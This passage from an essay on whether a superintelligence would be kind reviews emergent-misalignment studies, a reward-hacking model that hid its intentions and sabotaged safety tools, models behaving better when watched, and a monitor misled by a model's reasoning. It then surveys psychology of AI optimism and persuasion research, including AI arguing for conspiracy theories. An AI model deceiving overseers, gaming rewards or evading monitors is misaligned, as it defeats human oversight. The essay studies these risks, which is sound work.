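Training can also undo good conduct easily. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, started with GPT-4o, which gave no misaligned answers to their test questions. They trained it further on 6,000 programming tasks in which every answer contained an undisclosed security flaw. When they then asked it questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world, about 20% of its answers were misaligned. Some recommended that AI enslave humans, and others praised Nazi ideology.

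The researchers call this "emergent misalignment", because narrow training on one kind of bad behaviour spreads to unrelated conduct. Training on secure code did not have this effect, so extra training alone wasn't the cause. Training on the same flawed code didn't have it either when the user had asked for the flaws, for instance to teach a class. The model seems to learn the character that its training examples imply. Someone who quietly slips flaws into a stranger's program is probably untrustworthy in other ways, and the model generalises to those too.

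Later work suggests that this character is already there before the narrow training starts. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified a pattern in a model's internal activity. Blocking the pattern during training on bad examples reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero. Adding it to a model that had received no such training produced misaligned answers, and adding it more strongly produced more of them. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) used a model's internal activity before the narrow training to predict how well aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. The helpful assistant seems to be one of several characters a model can produce, and developers have made it the usual one.

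Greater capability has not reliably protected models from this. Betley and colleagues found hardly any emergent misalignment in weaker models, but misaligned answers rose to about 50% in GPT-4.1, a more capable model than GPT-4o. The latest follow-up, by Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear relationship with size. They trained eight open models on each of 13 sets of bad examples and tested them for eight kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, discrimination and flattery. They excluded test questions on the subject of the training, and they scored each change as

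Δ = (r′ − r) / (1 − r),

where r is the rate of misbehaviour before the training and r′ the rate after it. A model that goes from 20% to 60%, for example, has used up half of its room to get worse, so it scores 0.5.

The average score ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The two newest models had the lowest scores, which is encouraging. But the training method may have had little effect on Qwen3.8-27B, because it left much of that model's unusual architecture untouched. The other new model, Gemma-4-31B, averaged 0.079 but scored 0.425 on deception.

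Domingues and colleagues also criticise how others have measured the problem, since most studies ask a few general questions and report one number. When they put the usual eight questions to their own models, training on insecure code appeared to have no effect, but their longer test showed a rise in discrimination. A short test can therefore miss changes in a model's behaviour.

Emergent misalignment can arise even when nobody chooses bad examples on purpose. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes an experiment that Anthropic ran in real programming environments from Claude's development and published in November 2025. The experimental model learned to get rewards by cheating. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained or told it to do any of this.

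Most of these experiments measure answers to test questions, and Betley and colleagues accept that such answers may not predict harm in practice. A little further training on harmless examples also often reduces the damage considerably. Still, the experiments show that a model's good character can depend on details of later training that seem to have little to do with character, which makes it hard to rely on that character lasting. They don't show that ordinary chatbots are secretly wicked.

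### From today's models to a superintelligence

The good conduct of current models is evidence that should make us more hopeful about building good systems. Before chatbots existed, someone could reasonably have feared that no machine would ever grasp what people mean by "be helpful and don't hurt anyone". Models now act on such instructions in millions of conversations. But several things weaken the inference from their conduct to that of a superintelligence.

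Tests miss rare failures. If a model behaves well in 150 independent runs, its true failure rate could be as high as 2% (0.98¹⁵⁰ is about 0.05, so a model with that rate would pass about one time in 20). A failure rate of one in 100,000 would produce ten failures a day in a system that made a million decisions daily. How much these failures matter depends on what the system can do, since a chatbot might give a rude reply but a superintelligence might do something irreversible.

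Tests can also miss common failures if they don't include the situations that trigger them. Anthropic audited Mythos 5 before releasing it, but had never given a model a security exercise that had no permitted solution and gave mixed signs of whether it was real. Monitoring can miss failures too. When researchers ran one of Anthropic's AI monitors on the worst incident, it flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions, because the monitor accepted the model's reasoning that nothing was real. When they hid that reasoning, the monitor flagged about half.

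A more capable system may also behave well because it knows that people are watching, which makes its good behaviour weaker evidence that it cares about them. Suppose, using invented figures, that someone thinks a system is as likely to care about people as not, and that a caring system would pass a test 99% of the time. If an uncaring system is too simple to recognise the test and would pass 30% of the time, a pass raises the probability that the system cares from 50% to 0.99 / (0.99 + 0.30), or about 77%. If an uncaring system is clever enough to pass 90% of the time, a pass raises the probability to only about 52%.

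There is already some evidence that a model's answers depend on who it thinks will see them. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when researchers told it that no outside observer would see its answers. Anthropic expects auditing to become harder as models improve, partly because they may recognise tests and behave better during them.

The largest difference is in power. *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025), a review of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, reports their argument that an AI people can safely test is "operating under a different regime" from one that could kill everyone. They compare relying on earlier methods to expecting a spacecraft to survive near Mars because it passed its tests on Earth. They also note that evolution favoured people who survived and had children, but people ended up craving ice cream. Similarly, training could produce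 a system that behaves well in familiar conditions but pursues something else when it has more options.

### Could good values spread as well?

The best reply is that good values may also carry over to new situations, and emergent misalignment gives this some support. A model that treats a sabotaged program as a sign of generally bad character may also treat honest work as a sign of good character. Betley and colleagues report that training on harmless examples can reduce misalignment even when the examples all come from one unrelated subject.

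Anthropic's results also support this. Scores for biased reasoning fell from an average of roughly 5 out of 10 in many older models to less than 2 in Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, although the company hadn't been tracking it closely when it trained them. Training on other things apparently reduced it too. If a system had learned from us to stop when someone objects, a habit Christiano sees in ordinarily kind people, its developers would not need to foresee every case.

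Kraus adds that evolution is a poor comparison because no engineer supervised it, whereas AI developers can pause, test a system and change what they find. He also doubts that there must be a sharp break between systems weak enough to study and those strong enough to be dangerous. If capability grows gradually, each generation could help developers align the next.

The reply is plausible, and it makes the pessimists' confidence look excessive. But it mostly describes how developers might succeed, which would depend on careful checking. If good values have a 95% chance of carrying over from each generation to the next, the chance that they survive ten generations is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If developers catch and repair four failures out of five, the chance of an unrepaired failure in each generation falls from 5% to 1%, and the chance of success over ten generations rises to about 90%. Developers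 can no longer make these repairs once a system is strong enough to stop them.

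## Why people keep reaching these conclusions

The arguments from wisdom, moral truth, curiosity and oneness share little except their conclusion, and people who have never heard any of them often reach it too, so something besides the arguments seems to lead people there. The best evidence on this comes from nine studies that Myers and Everett published in 2026, with 3,895 participants in all. They preregistered the studies, publicly recording their predictions and planned analyses before collecting the data.

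### Tom and OmegaAI

In the five main studies, participants read a short story about either a man called Tom or an AI called OmegaAI. In one version, experts had run a wide range of tests and rated the character's intelligence extremely high. In another version, they rated it very low. Participants then rated how moral, trustworthy and dangerous they expected the character to be, from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("very much").

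People who read about a clever AI might assume it is a better product from a more careful company. Several of the studies therefore used a before-and-after design. Participants rated an OmegaAI of very low intelligence, read that a breakthrough in machine learning had rapidly made it superintelligent, and rated it again. Tom became superintelligent by taking a pill. Only intelligence changed in the story, so participants who raised their moral ratings had inferred the moral improvement themselves.

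In the last three studies, Myers and Everett told participants to think of intelligence only as the ability to achieve one's goals, which is close to Bostrom's narrow definition. They also measured moral competence and moral motivation separately, averaging the answers to three questions for each. The motivation questions covered avoiding harm, helping others and fairness.

In Study 2b, expected moral motivation rose from 2.76 to 4.51 for the AI and from 3.94 to 4.78 for Tom. Psychologists often express such a change as

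d = average change ÷ standard deviation of the changes,

where the standard deviation measures how much participants differed in how far they moved. The AI's average rise was 1.75 points and the standard deviation was about 1.64, so d was 1.07. For Tom, d was 0.56. If the changes followed a bell curve, about 86% of participants raised their rating of the AI's motivation and about 71% raised Tom's.

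Study 3 asked people directly how the breakthrough would affect each trait, on a slider from −50 to 50 with "remain the same" in the middle. For the AI, the average answer was +19 for moral competence (d = 1.25) and +14 for moral motivation (d = 0.92), and the answers for Tom were almost identical. These values of d are large because people mostly agreed on the direction, but the expected rise in motivation was moderate.

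### More moral and often more dangerous

The table shows how greater intelligence changed people's expectations of the AI in each study, measured in d. The morality column shows results for moral motivation in the last three studies and for a single question about morality in the rest. For studies that compared two groups of people, d is the difference between the groups divided by the spread of ratings within them, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

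| Study | What participants compared or judged | Expected morality | Perceived danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot A | Optimistic or pessimistic forecasts about AI | +0.48 | +0.70 |
| Pilot B | An AI that succeeds or fails at vaccine research | +0.63 | −0.22 |
| Pilot C | A chatbot before and after a breakthrough | +0.22 | +0.80 |
| Pilot D | An autonomous AI before and after a breakthrough | +0.38 | +0.68 |
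| Study 1a | A clever or a stupid AI | +0.76 | 0.00 |
| Study 1b | A stupid AI before and after a breakthrough | +0.78 | +0.01 |
| Study 2a | An AI that is good or bad at reaching its goals | +0.89 | −0.08 |
| Study 2b | The same kind of AI before and after a breakthrough | +1.07 | −0.17 |
| Study 3 | The change they expected from a breakthrough | +0.92 | +0.46 |

Expected morality rose in every study. Perceived danger rose in four studies, barely changed in three, and fell slightly in two, one of which described an AI that had just found a promising vaccine.

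People can consistently believe that a cleverer AI is both more moral and more dangerous. Suppose someone believes that a breakthrough halves the chance that an AI will want to do harm, from 40% to 20%, but multiplies the harm it could do by ten. The expected harm is then five times as large. Myers and Everett suggest that these two effects work in opposite directions, which would explain why the results for danger are mixed. They worry that people who infer that a very capable machine is moral might be less alarmed by it than they otherwise would be.

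The wording of the question matters as well. Studies 2b and 3 used similar stories, but perceived danger fell slightly in Study 2b, where people rated the AI before and after the breakthrough, and rose in Study 3, where they said directly what the breakthrough would change. People in Study 2b had already rated the very stupid AI's danger at 4.68 out of 7, perhaps because they expected it to blunder.

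Participants also did not think that a superintelligence would be good. Myers and Everett asked them to compare the AI with an ordinary person, and in several studies, including 1a and 1b, participants still rated the clever AI as less moral on average. In Study 2b, they rated it only slightly above the average person in moral motivation. So the typical participant thinks that intelligence makes a machine more moral, which is a much weaker claim than a benign-by-nature argument needs.

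The results for trust show that people can distinguish knowing about morality from caring about others. In Study 3, people who expected an AI's moral motivation to rise more also expected its trustworthiness to rise more. Among people who expected the same rise in motivation, those who expected a larger rise in competence trusted the AI slightly less. Myers and Everett think this is because the AI then seems to be learning more about morality without caring more. So people seem wary of moral knowledge without concern, but by default they expect both to improve together.

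### How much the studies show

The wording of the stories encourages the answer that people gave. One reads, in part, "Given Tom's high intelligence", and then asks what he will be like. People usually assume that a fact mentioned just before a question is relevant to it. This influence is strongest in the before-and-after studies, where people answered the same questions twice and only one thing had changed in between. In Studies 1a and 2a, however, each person read just one version of the story and had no earlier rating to revise, yet the effects on expected morality were still 0.76 and 0.89. The repeated questions therefore can't be the whole explanation.

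The rating scale is ambiguous too. A score of 1 for morality could mean that the AI is immoral, like a tyrant, or that it has no morals at all, like a pocket calculator. When people raised the AI's score from 2.43 to 3.54 in Study 1b, some may have meant that it now had enough of a mind to have morals. The fairness question also included the words "unbiased and impartial", which sound partly like an intellectual skill, so the measure of motivation probably also measures some competence.

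All the participants were in the UK and signed up through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. They rated an imaginary machine after reading a few paragraphs, and nobody had to rely on it. Myers and Everett suggest repeating the work in other cultures and observing whether people actually trust an AI with something after seeing it perform well. The supplement also has a small inconsistency, since it links to a preregistration for Study 1a but elsewhere describes Study 1a as the only study without one.

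People who said they knew a lot about AI drew much the same inference as everyone else, and so did people who did well on a short quiz about it. But the quiz was too easy to separate experts from people who follow the news. In one study, most participants got every question right.

Together, the studies are good evidence that many British adults expect a cleverer machine to care more about others, but weaker evidence about how firmly they believe this or whether the belief would affect what they do.

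### Where the inference might come from

The halo effect, in which a good impression of one trait improves people's impressions of others, may be one reason. In *The Halo Effect*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) showed students one of two recorded interviews with the same lecturer, who behaved warmly in one and coldly in the other. Students who saw the warm interview also liked his looks and accent better. Similarly, people impressed by an AI's intelligence might assume that it is kind.

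The nine studies partly test this idea on AI. If the pattern were purely a halo effect, improving one good trait in the story should make the others look better too. Yet when participants in Pilot C read that the AI had become much more moral, their main rating of its intelligence hardly changed, going from 4.90 to 5.02. A halo effect should also make a clever AI look safer, but it often looked more dangerous. A halo effect may contribute to the pattern, but it doesn't explain it.

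People may instead be treating the machine as a person. In experiments by Clifford Nass and colleagues, people rated a computer more generously when that computer asked for the rating than when a different one did, as if to spare its feelings. People also seem to believe that clever humans tend to be more moral, because Tom's moral ratings went up with his intelligence in all five studies that included him. They could carry this belief over to machines without noticing.

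Myers and Everett doubt that this is enough, because the effect in Studies 1b and 2b was larger for the AI than for Tom. But the AI had much more room to improve. In Study 2b its moral motivation rating started more than a point below Tom's and finished a quarter of a point below, so people could have been rating it more like their picture of a clever human. In Studies 1a, 2a and 3, the effect did not differ reliably between the two. Myers and Everett have a better objection in the research they cite by Koverola and colleagues (2022), who found that people associated superhuman mental ability from brain technology with immorality. Evidently people don't apply "cleverer means kinder" to every humanlike mind, although a dislike of tampering with the body might explain that exception.

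People also tend to believe that everyone is good deep down. George Newman, Paul Bloom and Joshua Knobe found in *Value Judgments and the True Self* (2014) that people are more likely to say someone's true self has emerged when he changes for the better than when he changes for the worse. Thompson's account of the Unabomber fits this pattern because it treats kindness as innate and murder as the result of damage. Someone who thought of machines this way might expect greater intelligence to reveal their underlying goodness. But Newman and colleagues studied beliefs about humans, and the low moral ratings that participants gave a stupid AI don't suggest that they saw any underlying goodness in it.

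Religion supplies another possible model for superintelligence. Billions of people already have a concept of a mind far greater than ours, and in the best-known version that mind is perfectly good as well as all-knowing. *Thinking about God Increases Acceptance of Artificial Intelligence in Decision-Making* (Mustafa Karataş and Keisha Cutright, 2023) found that reminding people of God made them more willing to accept recommendations from an AI. The paper's explanation is that thinking about God makes people feel small and reminds them that humans are fallible. This connects religion with reliance on machines, but relying on a machine's recommendation is different from expecting it to be benevolent.

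In *Deep atheism and AI risk*, Carlsmith uses "deep atheism" to mean "a fundamental mistrust towards Nature, and towards bare intelligence", and he takes Yudkowsky as the model case. On this view, a person can stop believing in God and still trust that minds drift towards the good if left alone. This is a perceptive account of why the two sides find each other so baffling, but it comes from an essay, not an experiment. A simple test would be to give the OmegaAI story to religious and non-religious people and compare their answers.

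Critics most readily attribute these conclusions to wishful thinking. In *Motivated Skepticism*, Peter Ditto and David Lopez (1992) had people test their saliva with a paper strip that supposedly revealed an enzyme deficiency. Those who got the unwelcome result took longer to accept it and were more likely to retest. Somebody who thinks superintelligence is coming whatever we do has an obvious reason to be less critical of arguments that it will be kind. Yet the participants in the nine studies had no stake in OmegaAI, and they drew the same inference about Tom. Wishful thinking is a more plausible explanation for people who have spent their careers building AI, whom these studies didn't examine separately.

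Finally, people might assume that developers who make a machine cleverer will also make it behave well. Myers and Everett point out that their stories attributed the change to a breakthrough in intelligence alone, and that Tom has no designer. Still, the assumption would be reasonable about real products. Takemoto found that larger language models make judgments about moral dilemmas that are closer to people's, and developers work hard to train capable models to behave well. People who expect the next model to be better behaved may therefore be right, even if they are wrong about the reason. Myers and Everett warn that if people credit the good behaviour to intelligence, they will see less need for the safety work that produces it.

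Of these explanations, the one with the most support is that people treat machines as people. The evidence is that they also infer kindness from intelligence in humans, and that they apply other social habits to computers. The other explanations could easily contribute too. No experiment has yet compared them with AI as the subject.

### An expert who believed it

Specialists reach the same conclusion. J. Storrs Hall, who wrote a book on giving machines a conscience, argues that humans have become better because they have become smarter. In *The Age of Virtuous Machines*, he therefore expects AIs to develop "hyperhuman morality" and become wiser and kinder than we are. Even Eliezer Yudkowsky, now one of the best-known people arguing that superintelligence would probably kill everyone, thought in the 1990s that a superintelligence was bound to be moral. He wanted somebody to build one as fast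 as possible.

Yudkowsky's *My Childhood Death Spiral* describes how he came to believe that a superintelligence would be kind. His parents used to tell him that experience and maturity mattered more than intelligence, often when they were about to do something unwise, and he concluded that anyone who played down intelligence didn't understand it. In 1996 he came across the idea that smarter-than-human machines could set off an intelligence explosion. His admiration for intelligence then reinforced itself until he believed that even the speed of light would be no obstacle to such a mind. When someone objected that intelligence has nothing to do with being a good person, he thought they were in denial. He reasoned that he had used his intelligence to work out his own ethics, and that nobody could explain the prisoner's dilemma to a chimpanzee.

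This sounds a lot like a halo effect, and Yudkowsky calls it a spiral of happy beliefs about one thing. But he also had an argument, and his essay *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth* reconstructs the version he held in 1997. Either life has a meaning or it doesn't. If it doesn't, no outcome is better than any other, so that possibility makes no difference to what we should do. If it does, we need a superintelligence to tell us what it is, because humans have failed for millennia to find out. And if the superintelligence wiped us out, either that was the right thing to do or nothing was right or wrong in the first place.

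A little algebra shows where this goes wrong. Let m be the chance that anything matters, and let k be the chance that, if something does, the machine finds out what it is and acts on it. Building the machine gains G if it does so and loses L if it doesn't. The expected benefit of building it is

m × [kG − (1 − k)L].

Yudkowsky was right that m can't change the sign of this expression. If anything matters, whether to build depends only on the part in brackets. If the loss would be ten times the gain, k has to be above about 0.91 before building makes sense. But he had set k to 1 without noticing, which left out the case in which some things are right and the machine doesn't care. The missing step was therefore the motivation premise. He says he thought of "should" as something that would bind any mind that worked it out.

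Yudkowsky wrote these accounts years later and warns that his memory may be unreliable, but an email from December 1998 confirms the main point. Bostrom had written that a sufficiently intelligent mind should be able to recognise good and bad, but that "whether you are motivated to act" on that knowledge is a different question. He wanted people to build strong moral drives into any superintelligence. Yudkowsky (1998) replied that this was "exactly the wrong answer". He thought people should program an AI to look for correct answers, because any list of values they wrote down would contain mistakes. For example, a clumsy definition of "human" might lead the machine to keep people alive and screaming for ever. He even thought it would be immoral to make sure the AI was kind to us if kindness to us turned out not to be right.

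His worry about badly specified values was reasonable, and he still has it. But he had no reason to think that a machine without specified values would do better. Someone had explained the relevant distinction to him plainly, and he overlooked it.

The change took several years. Around 2000 he began working on how to give an AI a morality. By 2001, according to *Fighting a Rearguard Action Against the Truth*, he was describing this work as a contingency plan in case life turned out to be meaningless. That let him admit a 10% chance of having been wrong, and then 20%, while he kept rushing to build AI. *My Naturalistic Awakening* puts the final break after 2002, when he was writing a science fiction story about a device that had no mind but could force the future into a narrow range of outcomes. He compared the device with natural selection and human intelligence, and began to think of all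 three as processes that steer the world towards some result. He then saw that a machine could steer towards any result, depending on the goal someone gave it. As far as he could tell, his own 1997 design would have turned everything within reach into computers with no programs to run.

Yudkowsky blames his mistake on a double standard. He was good at finding flaws in arguments, but he asked whether he was allowed to believe the ones he liked and whether he was forced to believe the ones he didn't. Ditto and Lopez found the same habit in people who disliked their test results. Yudkowsky's explanation is plausible, but it comes from one unusual man looking back at views he now finds embarrassing, and the email records what he believed but not what caused the belief. Still, his case shows that high intelligence, years of thought and a clear objection from a good philosopher may not stop someone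 from making the inference.

### A worried public

Most Americans are uneasy about AI, even if the inference comes naturally. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October AP-NORC poll in which 64% of US adults said AI is developing too fast, 27% said the pace is about right and 8% said it is too slow. About eight in ten said it was extremely or very important for the government to ensure that AI stays under human control. In a September Quinnipiac University poll, 73% said they were concerned about a possible threat to human survival (*The Age Of Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). *Will AI harm humans?* (CBS News, 2026) reports that Americans want to slow the development of AI but not stop it, and that they are hopeful about what it will do for science.

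The polls and the experiments measure different things. Pollsters ask how worried people are about AI as a whole, while Myers and Everett asked what follows from making one machine cleverer. Participants in several of the studies thought, roughly, that a cleverer machine would be more moral than a less clever one but still less moral than the average person. Someone who believes this has good reason to want the machine kept under control.

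Much of the worry about AI is compatible with believing that a superintelligence would be kind, because the worry isn't about what a machine would want. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, says Americans are much more worried about people using AI to harm others than about AI itself threatening us. A truck driver in Minnesota told Ortutay and Sanders that his main concern was losing his job to self-driving trucks. Franzen believes a superintelligence would be kind but is afraid of what people will do with AI.

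The polls limit what we can conclude from the experiments, though they don't refute them. It seems common to infer morality from intelligence, but not to be confident that superintelligence will turn out well. The comparison is loose because the polls are American and the experiments British.

### Explaining a belief is not refuting it

None of these explanations shows that a superintelligence would be unkind. A man who believes his train leaves at noon because he likes the number 12 may still be right, and we have to check the timetable to find out. Similarly, whatever drew Hall to his argument, we have to check whether intelligence really did make humans better and whether the same cause would work in machines.

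How much weight to give widespread agreement depends partly on the psychology behind it. Suppose that 70% of people would say that cleverer machines are kinder if it were true, and that 60% would say so even if it were false. Someone who thought the claim 50% likely should then raise that estimate only to about 54% after hearing it from one stranger. Asking a thousand more strangers would add much less than it seems to, because the same habit of mind may have produced all their answers. Agreement would count for more if it came from people who had studied machines with different goals, or whose first impressions had pointed the other way.

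Psychology can influence pessimists too. Films about murderous robots may have shaped their expectations, and a person who has publicly predicted disaster has a reason to be less critical of arguments for it. Carlsmith's deep atheist starts out distrusting bare intelligence, but this distrust is no more a proof than the optimist's trust. Yudkowsky's change of mind doesn't show that his present view is correct either, since people sometimes overcorrect when they abandon a mistaken view.

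## What research shows about changing minds

Yudkowsky needed several years to give up the belief that a superintelligence was bound to be moral. Psychologists have mostly studied how much a page of text or a ten-minute conversation can change people's beliefs, and they have mainly tested plainly false ones, such as that NASA faked the moon landings. Hardly any have studied the belief that intelligence brings kindness.

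### Corrections and refutations

Correcting conspiracy theories and related misinformation has a reliable but modest average effect, according to several meta-analyses (which pool the results of many experiments) summarized in *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026). The effect often shrinks or vanishes among the most committed believers. One of those meta-analyses, *A meta-analysis of correction effects in science-relevant misinformation* (Chan and Albarracín, 2023), put the average at 0.19 standard deviations, with enough uncertainty that the true figure could be zero. An effect of that size would leave the average person who saw a correction with more accurate beliefs than about 58% of those who didn't.

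Teachers have had better results with refutation texts, which state a misconception, say that it is wrong and explain why. A refutation text on the seasons might begin by saying that many people think summer comes when Earth is closest to the Sun. Schroeder and Kucera (2022), in *Refutation Text Facilitates Learning*, pooled 44 comparisons with 3,869 participants and found that people learned about 0.41 standard deviations more from such texts than from ordinary ones. Most people don't care much about what causes the seasons, so the effect may be smaller for beliefs they do care about.

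Explaining what is wrong with an argument may not convince anyone, but it probably won't strengthen their belief. Many people once feared that it would. In 2010 the political scientists Brendan Nyhan and Jason Reifler reported that some American conservatives believed more firmly that Iraq had had weapons of mass destruction after they read a correction. Wood and Porter (2019), in *The Elusive Backfire Effect*, tested corrections on 52 issues with more than 10,100 people and found no general tendency for them to strengthen false beliefs.

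A correction can address the topic or the speaker's technique. *Effective strategies for rebutting science denialism in public discussions* (Schmid and Betsch, 2019) reports six experiments, with 1,773 participants in total, in which someone argued against a scientific finding, such as the safety of vaccines. Some participants then received a reply about the topic, which gave the evidence that vaccines are safe. Others received a reply about the technique, which pointed out that the speaker was demanding perfect safety, something no medicine offers. Leaving the speaker unanswered had the worst effect. Both kinds of reply reduced the speaker's influence, and using them together did not work detectably better than using one.

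The argument from wisdom is flawed in technique as well as content, because it uses "wise" in two different senses. Pointing this out would also answer other arguments that make the same switch. But Schmid and Betsch studied replies to people who deny well-established science, whereas the claim that a superintelligence will be kind is a forecast that nobody can yet check. It would also be unfair to treat an honest mistake about a word as a rhetorical trick.

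### Warnings in advance

Inoculation means showing people a weak version of a misleading argument, along with its refutation, before they encounter the full version. The psychologist William McGuire developed the idea in the 1960s by analogy with vaccines. Banas and Rains's *A Meta-Analysis of Research on Inoculation Theory* (2010) found that inoculated people resisted later persuasion better than people who weren't prepared, by about 0.43 standard deviations. A systematic review, *The efficacy of interventions in reducing belief in conspiracy theories*, found effects of 0.3 to 0.56 in three comparisons that prepared people to resist persuasion tactics. Most of the other priming tasks in the review had small or very small effects.

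*A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (2026) found that even a general warning gave people some protection when they read it before talking to an AI that tried to change their views. The researchers randomly chose who would read the warning.

Inoculation can make people resist good arguments as well as bad ones. An optimist could warn an audience that "doomers" will try to frighten them with stories about paperclips, and a pessimist could warn the same audience about wishful thinking. Each warning might make listeners more resistant without helping them judge which side has the stronger case.

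### Conversations between people

Deep canvassing is a form of doorstep campaigning in which the canvasser asks questions without judging the answers, and both people tell stories from their own lives. Broockman and Kalla tested it with 501 voters in Miami in *Durably reducing transphobia* (2016). A conversation of about ten minutes reduced prejudice against transgender people for at least three months. *Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (2020), by the same researchers, reports three field experiments with 6,869 voters. The effects lasted at least four months but were small, at about 0.08 standard deviations. Conversations with arguments but no exchange of stories had no detectable effect.

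These studies measured how people felt about immigrants and transgender people. Beliefs about what happened or will happen seem to respond to different approaches. Orosz, Krekó and colleagues (2016), in *Changing Conspiracy Beliefs through Rationality and Ridiculing*, tested three ways of countering conspiracy theories on 813 Hungarians. Rational counterarguments and ridicule of believers both reduced belief, but asking participants to empathise with the people the theories blame did not. Ridicule is still a poor choice in a conversation someone hopes to continue, and participants in this online experiment didn't have to face the person mocking them.

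### Talking to an AI about a conspiracy theory

The largest effects in this field come from conversations with a language model. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, asked Americans to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that persuaded them. GPT-4 Turbo then tried to change their minds by answering that evidence in a three-round conversation lasting about eight minutes. A control group talked with the AI about an unrelated topic.

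On a scale from 0 ("definitely false") to 100 ("definitely true"), belief fell by 16.8 points more among people who discussed their theory than in the control group (d = 1.15). In a second experiment, the difference was 12.3 points (d = 0.79). In the first experiment, 27.4% of the people who discussed their theory ended below the midpoint, compared with 2.4% of the control group. The researchers followed up with these participants after ten days and after two months and found no significant return to the old belief. Among people who called the theory extremely important to their view of the world, belief fell by only about 6 points.

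A professional fact-checker rated 99.2% of the AI's claims true and none false, according to Scimex's *EXPERT REACTION*. In September 2026 Costello and colleagues corrected the study's data, which reduced the number of people in the main analyses from 2,190 to 2,044. The overall result, a fall of about 20% that lasted two months, still holds.

*Just the Facts*, the 2026 follow-up, investigated why this works. In its first experiment, 1,290 believers talked to versions of the AI that each lacked one feature of the original.

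| Version of the conversation | Average fall in belief (points) |
|---|---|
| Original conversation | 10.9 |
| AI told to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| AI's replies about half as long | 13.8 |
| Exchange presented as a debate | 11.9 |
| People told that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| AI told to use no facts or reasoned arguments | 3.8 |

Only the last change clearly weakened the effect. Without facts, the AI used analogies, stories and appeals to feeling, which achieved little. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of at least 6 or 7 points between versions, so smaller ones may exist.

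In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single message tailored to the person's belief reduced that belief almost as much as a conversation did. Belief fell by 11.8 points after the message, 14.6 after the conversation and 1.4 in the control group. After adjusting for starting beliefs, Costello and colleagues estimate that the message had 79% of the conversation's effect (plausible range 58% to 101%). They measured belief only immediately afterwards, so these experiments can't show whether a message's effect lasts as long as a conversation's.

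Trust in the source matters somewhat. People who trusted AI more changed their minds more, though those with low trust still moved by about 11 points. Boissin, Costello and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with large language models reduce conspiracy beliefs*, found that the conversations also worked on people who thought they were talking to a human. Ballot, van de Sande and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots reduce health-related conspiracy beliefs*, go further and conclude that a chatbot succeeds even though people see it as a machine. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, ChatGPT was less able to talk people out of misconceptions about economics when they thought it was politically biased.

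These results are encouraging for people who prefer to persuade by explaining rather than by charm. The AI seems to have an advantage because it can draw on detailed information about whatever theory a person brings up, and a well-prepared human might do as well. In the second experiment, people who had already heard many counterarguments changed their views about as much as people who hadn't, but people who thought those earlier counterarguments were weak changed their views less.

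### Persuasion that works for falsehoods

In the largest study of persuasion by AI, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had 19 language models argue with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. They randomly told the models to use one of eight strategies. Models told to give plenty of facts and evidence moved opinions the most, by 10.6 percentage points, compared with 8.3 for models told only to be as persuasive as they could. Models told to imitate deep canvassing did worse than those given that simple instruction, perhaps because a machine has no personal experiences to share. Giving a model information about the person it was talking to added less than half a point on average.

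Each extra factual claim in a conversation was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. But the models that made the most claims also tended to make more false ones. A March 2025 version of GPT-4o made accurate claims 62% of the time when told to pack in information and 78% of the time otherwise. In the conditions Hackenburg and colleagues estimate to be most persuasive, about 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% on average. The false claims seem to have been a by-product, because a model they explicitly told to make things up was no more persuasive.

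The conversations were 41% to 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message on the same issue, so the message had 66% to 71% of the conversation's effect, not far from the 79% in *Just the Facts*. After a month, between 36% and 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained. The effect faded faster than it did with conspiracy theories, maybe because people keep hearing both sides of a political question. Many people might not sit through such a conversation outside an experiment, a doubt that the AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* also raises.

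*AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained* (Costello, Pelrine and colleagues, 2026) tested whether the truth has an advantage in persuasion. The participants were 3,996 Americans who were unsure about a conspiracy theory. An AI argued against the theory with some of them and for it with others. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false.

With the ordinary version of GPT-4o, belief fell by 12.9 points when the AI argued against the theory and rose by 11.9 when it argued in favour. Participants thought the AI that misled them gave stronger arguments and was more collaborative. When the researchers told the model to use only accurate arguments, it still lowered belief by 11.0 points but raised it by only 4.6. Subtracting the rise from the fall gives a rough measure of how far persuasion favours the truth:

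12.9 − 11.9 = 1.0 without the instruction, and

11.0 − 4.6 = 6.4 with it.

The remaining 4.6 points matter too, because fewer than 6% of the claims that the AI made for the theories under the instruction were clearly false. It was leading people towards mostly false conclusions with mostly true statements. Someone could also mislead an audience with true findings about intelligence and kindness, by citing only the Swedish finding that cleverer men give more to charity or only the British finding that cleverer people endorse moral principles less strongly.

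Arguments against the theories caused very large changes of mind more often than arguments for them did. When the AI later corrected its own false claims, people believed the theories less than they had at the start. A newer model, GPT-5.2, almost always refused to promote the theories.

### Tests of arguments about AI risk

Only a few studies have tested arguments about AI, and most of those concern whether AI might destroy us rather than whether it would be kind. AI Impacts, a project that studies the future of AI, tested the arguments from its list *Ten arguments that AI is an existential risk* on about 570 Americans. *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument that AI is risky?* reports that participants estimated the probability that advanced AI would lead to human extinction or substantial disempowerment, read one argument, and then estimated it again. Their initial estimates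 averaged 24%, with a median of 11%.

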